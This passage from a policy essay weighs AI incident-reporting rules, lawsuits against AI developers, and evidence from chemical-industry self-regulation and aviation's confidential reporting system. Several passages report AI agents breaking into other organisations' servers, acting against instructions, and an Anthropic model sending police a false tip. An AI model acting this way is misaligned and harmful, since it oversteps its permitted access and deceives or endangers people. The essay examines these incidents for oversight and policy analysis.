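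OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory had identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards, and its new framework for identifying when agents go against instructions. He also said OpenAI would continue to engage constructively with Bonta's office.

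The objection that OpenAI was singled out has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations and California has not sued Anthropic. But no other developer has had an attack on the scale of the Hugging Face incident. The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation, which is unrelated to what happened at other laboratories. Pusateri's published remarks don't answer that allegation in any detail.

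Four non-profit organisations, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, have filed a broader suit under the same Californian law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. Every company that signed the White House Accord except Nvidia therefore faces a suit over agent incidents, from private plaintiffs if not from the state.

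### Where developers and Congress stand on binding rules

Signing voluntary texts has not reliably predicted whether a developer will support legislation. OpenAI signed the White House, Seoul and EU texts, but its leaders opposed SB 1047. In August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had also opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in 2025, before it became law.

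OpenAI seems to have asked mainly for preventive measures. According to a news summary republished by the cryptocurrency company Cobo, it proposed that developers should have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and should strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Compulsory monitoring would have addressed the biggest weakness in the summer's disclosures, which was how long companies took to notice what had happened. But unless California also widened its definition of a critical safety incident, a company could detect another attack like the one on Hugging Face within minutes and still have no duty to report it.

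The request may also be self-interested. OpenAI had to improve its monitoring after July anyway, and a law would impose the same cost on its competitors. That doesn't make the proposal a bad one, since a company that wants to be careful has good reason to worry about rivals that spend less on safety.

Congress has not passed a reporting requirement, and several bills on the subject have stalled. The narrow antitrust exemption that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed would make voluntary sharing easier without requiring it. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom opposing SB 1047 and called the risks behind it "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the summer's attacks that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna said that federal regulation would be better and that he wanted an AI Safety Institute with power over reinforcement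 learning, the kind of training he blamed for the OpenAI incident.

A single federal rule would spare developers from reporting the same event to three states on different deadlines. It would also suit the subject better, because states have little expertise in national security. But Congress did not write one in the two years after the SB 1047 letter.

On 4 September, legislators from the three states with reporting laws asked the leading AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They included Wiener and Alex Bores, who wrote New York's first AI safety bill. Both had spent years arguing for binding rules, but the laws in New York and Illinois would not take effect until January, and companies could agree to a pact within weeks.

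## Evidence on enforcement from chemicals, pollution control and aviation

AI companies could arrange a safety pact quickly, but there is no good test in AI of whether one would work without enforcement. Nobody has compared developers that made a voluntary promise with similar developers that didn't, and there is no consistent record of incidents from before the promises began. Other industries have run voluntary programmes for decades, and researchers had enough data on a few of them to compare participants with similar companies that didn't join.

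### Responsible Care without sanctions

The best-studied programme is Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry's trade association launched in the late 1980s. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. One principle was to report chemical hazards promptly to officials, employees, customers and the public. AI developers now make similar promises about incidents.

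The codes specified procedures but let each company set its own targets. A company could use less office paper to meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked.

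King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which US plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, so there were many non-members to compare them with. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

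Members were dirtier than comparable non-members to begin with. This fits the theory that companies with more to hide have more to gain from a respectable label, although members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox then looked at how fast companies' total emissions fell each year, before and after the programme began:

| | Change in the yearly rate of improvement from 1990 |
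|---|---|
| Non-members | 10.8 percentage points faster |
| Members | 1.7 percentage points faster |
| Members compared with non-members | 9.1 percentage points slower |

Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. If nobody had compared members with non-members, the association could have presented this as proof that its programme worked. The studies that score AI commitments lack such a comparison with companies that made no commitments.

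Members also improved more slowly on a second measure, emissions relative to plants of the same size and type. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. They therefore doubt that the programme did harm, and are more confident that it did not help its members. They suggest that Responsible Care could have drawn attention to the companies outside it, which then cleaned up faster. If so, comparing members with non-members makes the programme look worse than it was.

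### More pollution, but fewer accidents

Companies chose whether to join, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. If companies that were struggling to cut pollution joined to get help, members would improve slowly even if the programme were useful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this. They also criticised the data King and Lenox had used to estimate changes in plant size, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the ratio to the previous year as 0.8, 8 or 80.

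Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's solution relies on a company joining Responsible Care as a whole, while each of its plants pollutes separately. Suppose Dow Chemical faces strict regulators at a plant in New Jersey. Dow has to clean up there anyway, so joining costs it less, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey gives Louisiana's managers no direct reason to pollute more or less. Comparing plants whose membership depends on pressure elsewhere in the company therefore comes closer to a random experiment. The method fails if a cleaner process developed in New Jersey spreads to Louisiana, although they ran statistical checks for this.

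An early version of the analysis found no reduction in pollution from membership. The final version, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining cancelled out three to four years of the usual decline.

The same two researchers got a very different result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with non-members that had similar characteristics, the estimate was only 0.66. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both methods showed a reduction, and even the smaller one would save about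 $180 million a year.

Self-interest is a plausible reason for the difference. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. The company's own gain in the disclosure inequality is therefore larger for accident prevention. AI developers likewise seem readier to share information that protects their own businesses.

Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies increased after a major crisis and decreased once the industry set up the programme. The companies got some of what they wanted whether or not they polluted less. An AI pact could likewise reassure investors and legislators without changing how developers handle incidents.

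### What outside certification added

Outsiders who tried to check members' openness had little success. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organisation, phoned 192 Responsible Care plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the required information.

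The association then made independent certification compulsory from 2005. Accredited auditing firms visit each member's headquarters and plants, and members must renew the certificate every three years. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explain that auditors check whether a company has a working system for setting and pursuing environmental goals. The certificate doesn't require any particular level of emissions.

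They estimated the effect of certification by comparing how members' and non-members' emissions changed after 2005. If members' emissions fell by 30 tonnes and those of similar non-members by 25, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 5 tonnes. The comparison removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession or a new federal rule.

In the final version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) applied this method to 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied it to accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. A large average benefit would probably have shown up in these results, but a small one could have been lost in the variation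 between plants.

Auditing may have had little room to reduce accidents further. Li and colleagues suggest in their 2014 draft that safety was already in every company's interest, with or without an auditor. They also found that membership itself no longer reduced accidents significantly between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up.

For pollution, what the auditors checked may matter more, because a company can have an excellent procedure for setting goals and still set modest ones. The audits that Illinois will require of AI developers have the same weakness. If auditors also had to report how many incidents the company found and how long it took to find them, outsiders would have a measure of results more like an emissions figure.

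Other evidence on certification is more encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues cite two systematic studies of ISO 14001, the international environmental standard on which Responsible Care modelled its certificate, and both found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Companies generally choose to seek ISO 14001 certification, while Responsible Care imposed its version on every member, including reluctant ones. This might explain why the results differ. If so, certification helps least at reluctant companies, which are the ones outsiders worry about most.

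### Surveillance and threats under the Clean Air Act

Unlike these studies, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines what happens when a regulator is watching closely. Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. They compared organisations that had committed to police themselves to find out which ones later improved their compliance.

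Organisations were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators heavily monitored both them and their competitors, as the disclosure inequality predicts. Monitoring competitors also matters because a company that spends money on compliance then has less reason to fear being undercut by a careless rival.

More surprisingly, organisations were more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel suggest that a company that promises under threat may do just enough to make the threat go away, while one that promises freely is more likely to believe in what it is doing. But regulators presumably threaten companies they already distrust, and those companies might have broken their promises anyway.

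Organisations with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments, so a voluntary programme is a poor way to reform the worst performers. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. Their finding on threats concerns the moment a company makes a promise, and it doesn't imply that regulators should give up penalties for breaking the law.

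This evidence tentatively suggests that pressing reluctant AI developers to sign commitments may achieve less than monitoring all developers closely. The Super Intelligence Force did nearly the opposite in October 2026, when it demanded immediate reports with no evident way to detect a failure to report.

The American nuclear industry has a voluntary body backed by a regulator. Operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 to inspect each other's plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who considers the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He credits the threat of sanctions, but also the small number of companies in the industry and the regulation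 that limited competition among them. There are also few AI developers, but they compete fiercely.

### How aviation collects confidential reports

Certification and surveillance make failures harder to hide, while the US Aviation Safety Reporting System makes it safer to admit them.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. The present system began in 1976.

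It works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else in aviation sends NASA a description of an unsafe event or condition. The form has a separate strip for the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts look for accidents and crimes, which the system excludes. They pass reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, with the reporter's identity attached.
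3. They read the remaining reports for hazards and may phone the reporter with questions. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without saying who reported it.
4. NASA stamps the identification strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no record of the name. It also removes other details that could identify the people involved.
5. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA discusses some of them in a monthly newsletter for pilots.

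Federal rules bar the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern an accident or a crime. The FAA may still learn about a violation in some other way, for example from radar data. The reporter can then produce the stamped strip, and the FAA will waive the fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of qualification or competence.
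- The FAA has not found the person guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

The waiver removes only the penalty, so the FAA can still record the violation. It doesn't cover deliberate violations. These limits partly answer the objection that legal protection for AI incident reports would shield negligence. A pilot can't keep flying carelessly and avoid the penalty each time by reporting it, because a second violation within five years would not qualify.

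The system also gives pilots a self-interested reason to report. A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude doesn't know whether the FAA noticed, and filing a short report is free and can protect the pilot from a penalty if it did. The federal practices for AI incidents, by contrast, offer developers no reward for reporting.

### More reports, and perhaps more safety

People in aviation have sent NASA more than 2 million reports since 1976, including about 100,000 a year recently. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the recipient and have something to gain. The number of reports has also grown because many airlines now run their own reporting programmes and forward the reports to NASA.

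It is much harder to show that the reports made flying safer. As with AI incidents, the number of reports is a poor measure of danger, and NASA warns against using the database to estimate how often a problem occurs. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but over the same decades aircraft gained better collision and terrain warnings and airlines improved their training. The system covers the whole country, so there is no group of American pilots without it to compare against.

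The system was created to help people find and fix particular hazards, such as confusing charts or similar-sounding names for radio beacons, and it has plainly done so. The 1974 crash shows how much one shared warning can matter. But nobody seems to have measured the system's effect on accidents the way researchers measured the effect of Responsible Care on pollution. The case for copying it in AI therefore rests on its success at collecting information and the reasonable assumption that somebody will act on that information.

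### Where the comparison with AI fails

Responsible Care resembles the AI commitments in several ways. Chemical companies wrote its rules after public confidence had fallen, each member set its own targets, and the association rarely if ever punished members. Its record is a fair reason to doubt that a similarly designed AI pact would change much. The comparison is weaker evidence about what would work instead, for reasons that also make AI harder to study.

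The most obvious problem is sample size. The chemical studies covered thousands of plants and many companies that had not joined, while the Frontier Model Forum has six members. Estimates from Finger and Gamper-Rabindran imply that without the programme there would have been about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants each year. At that rate, six developers would have about one accident every four years, and researchers would need decades to detect a two-thirds reduction. AI developers clearly have more incidents than that, but nobody counts them consistently.

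A small industry also makes anonymity nearly impossible. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. If a similar system for AI published a report of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, readers would know which developer had sent it, even with every name removed. The system would have to keep more of each report secret, so fewer people could learn from it. Individual employees would be easier to protect than their companies, although the dismissals at OpenAI suggest that an engineer might not feel safe reporting an incident that only three people knew about.

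Trade secrets also make incident reporting harder for AI companies. A full account of an agent's behaviour may reveal how its developer trained it, whereas a pilot's account of a missed instruction doesn't help a rival build aircraft. Waiving penalties doesn't remove this risk, so a safe harbour copied from aviation would probably bring in fewer reports from AI companies than from pilots, unless the recipient could also keep the companies' secrets.

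A pilot usually knows within minutes or hours that something has gone wrong, but Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. A ten-day deadline that begins when the company becomes aware of an incident would not have led Anthropic to report this one earlier. Aviation's rule works because pilots are present when they make mistakes, and because controllers and radar often detect those mistakes too. A safe harbour for AI companies would need to come with a duty to search for incidents.

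The requirement that a violation be inadvertent would also need rewriting. When an AI agent breaks into a server, no employee has broken a rule on purpose, so almost every incident might qualify as inadvertent. A developer whose staff saw warning signs and let a test continue would qualify as easily as one caught by surprise. Whoever applies the rule would have to judge what people at the company knew and did, which is harder than judging whether a pilot meant to leave an assigned altitude.

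AI has no equivalent of the independent records that researchers used to test Responsible Care, and this may be the most serious gap. The test was possible only because a separate law had required both members and non-members to report their emissions since 1987, before the programme began. The companies supplied the data, which were imperfect but covered almost the whole industry in a common format. King and Lenox warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible".

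Better records would not solve the problem completely. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in other concentrated industries almost every company joins a programme at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison. The new reporting duties in New York and Illinois also apply to all large developers at once, so researchers will be able to compare the years before and after, but they will have no similar group of developers not covered by the law.
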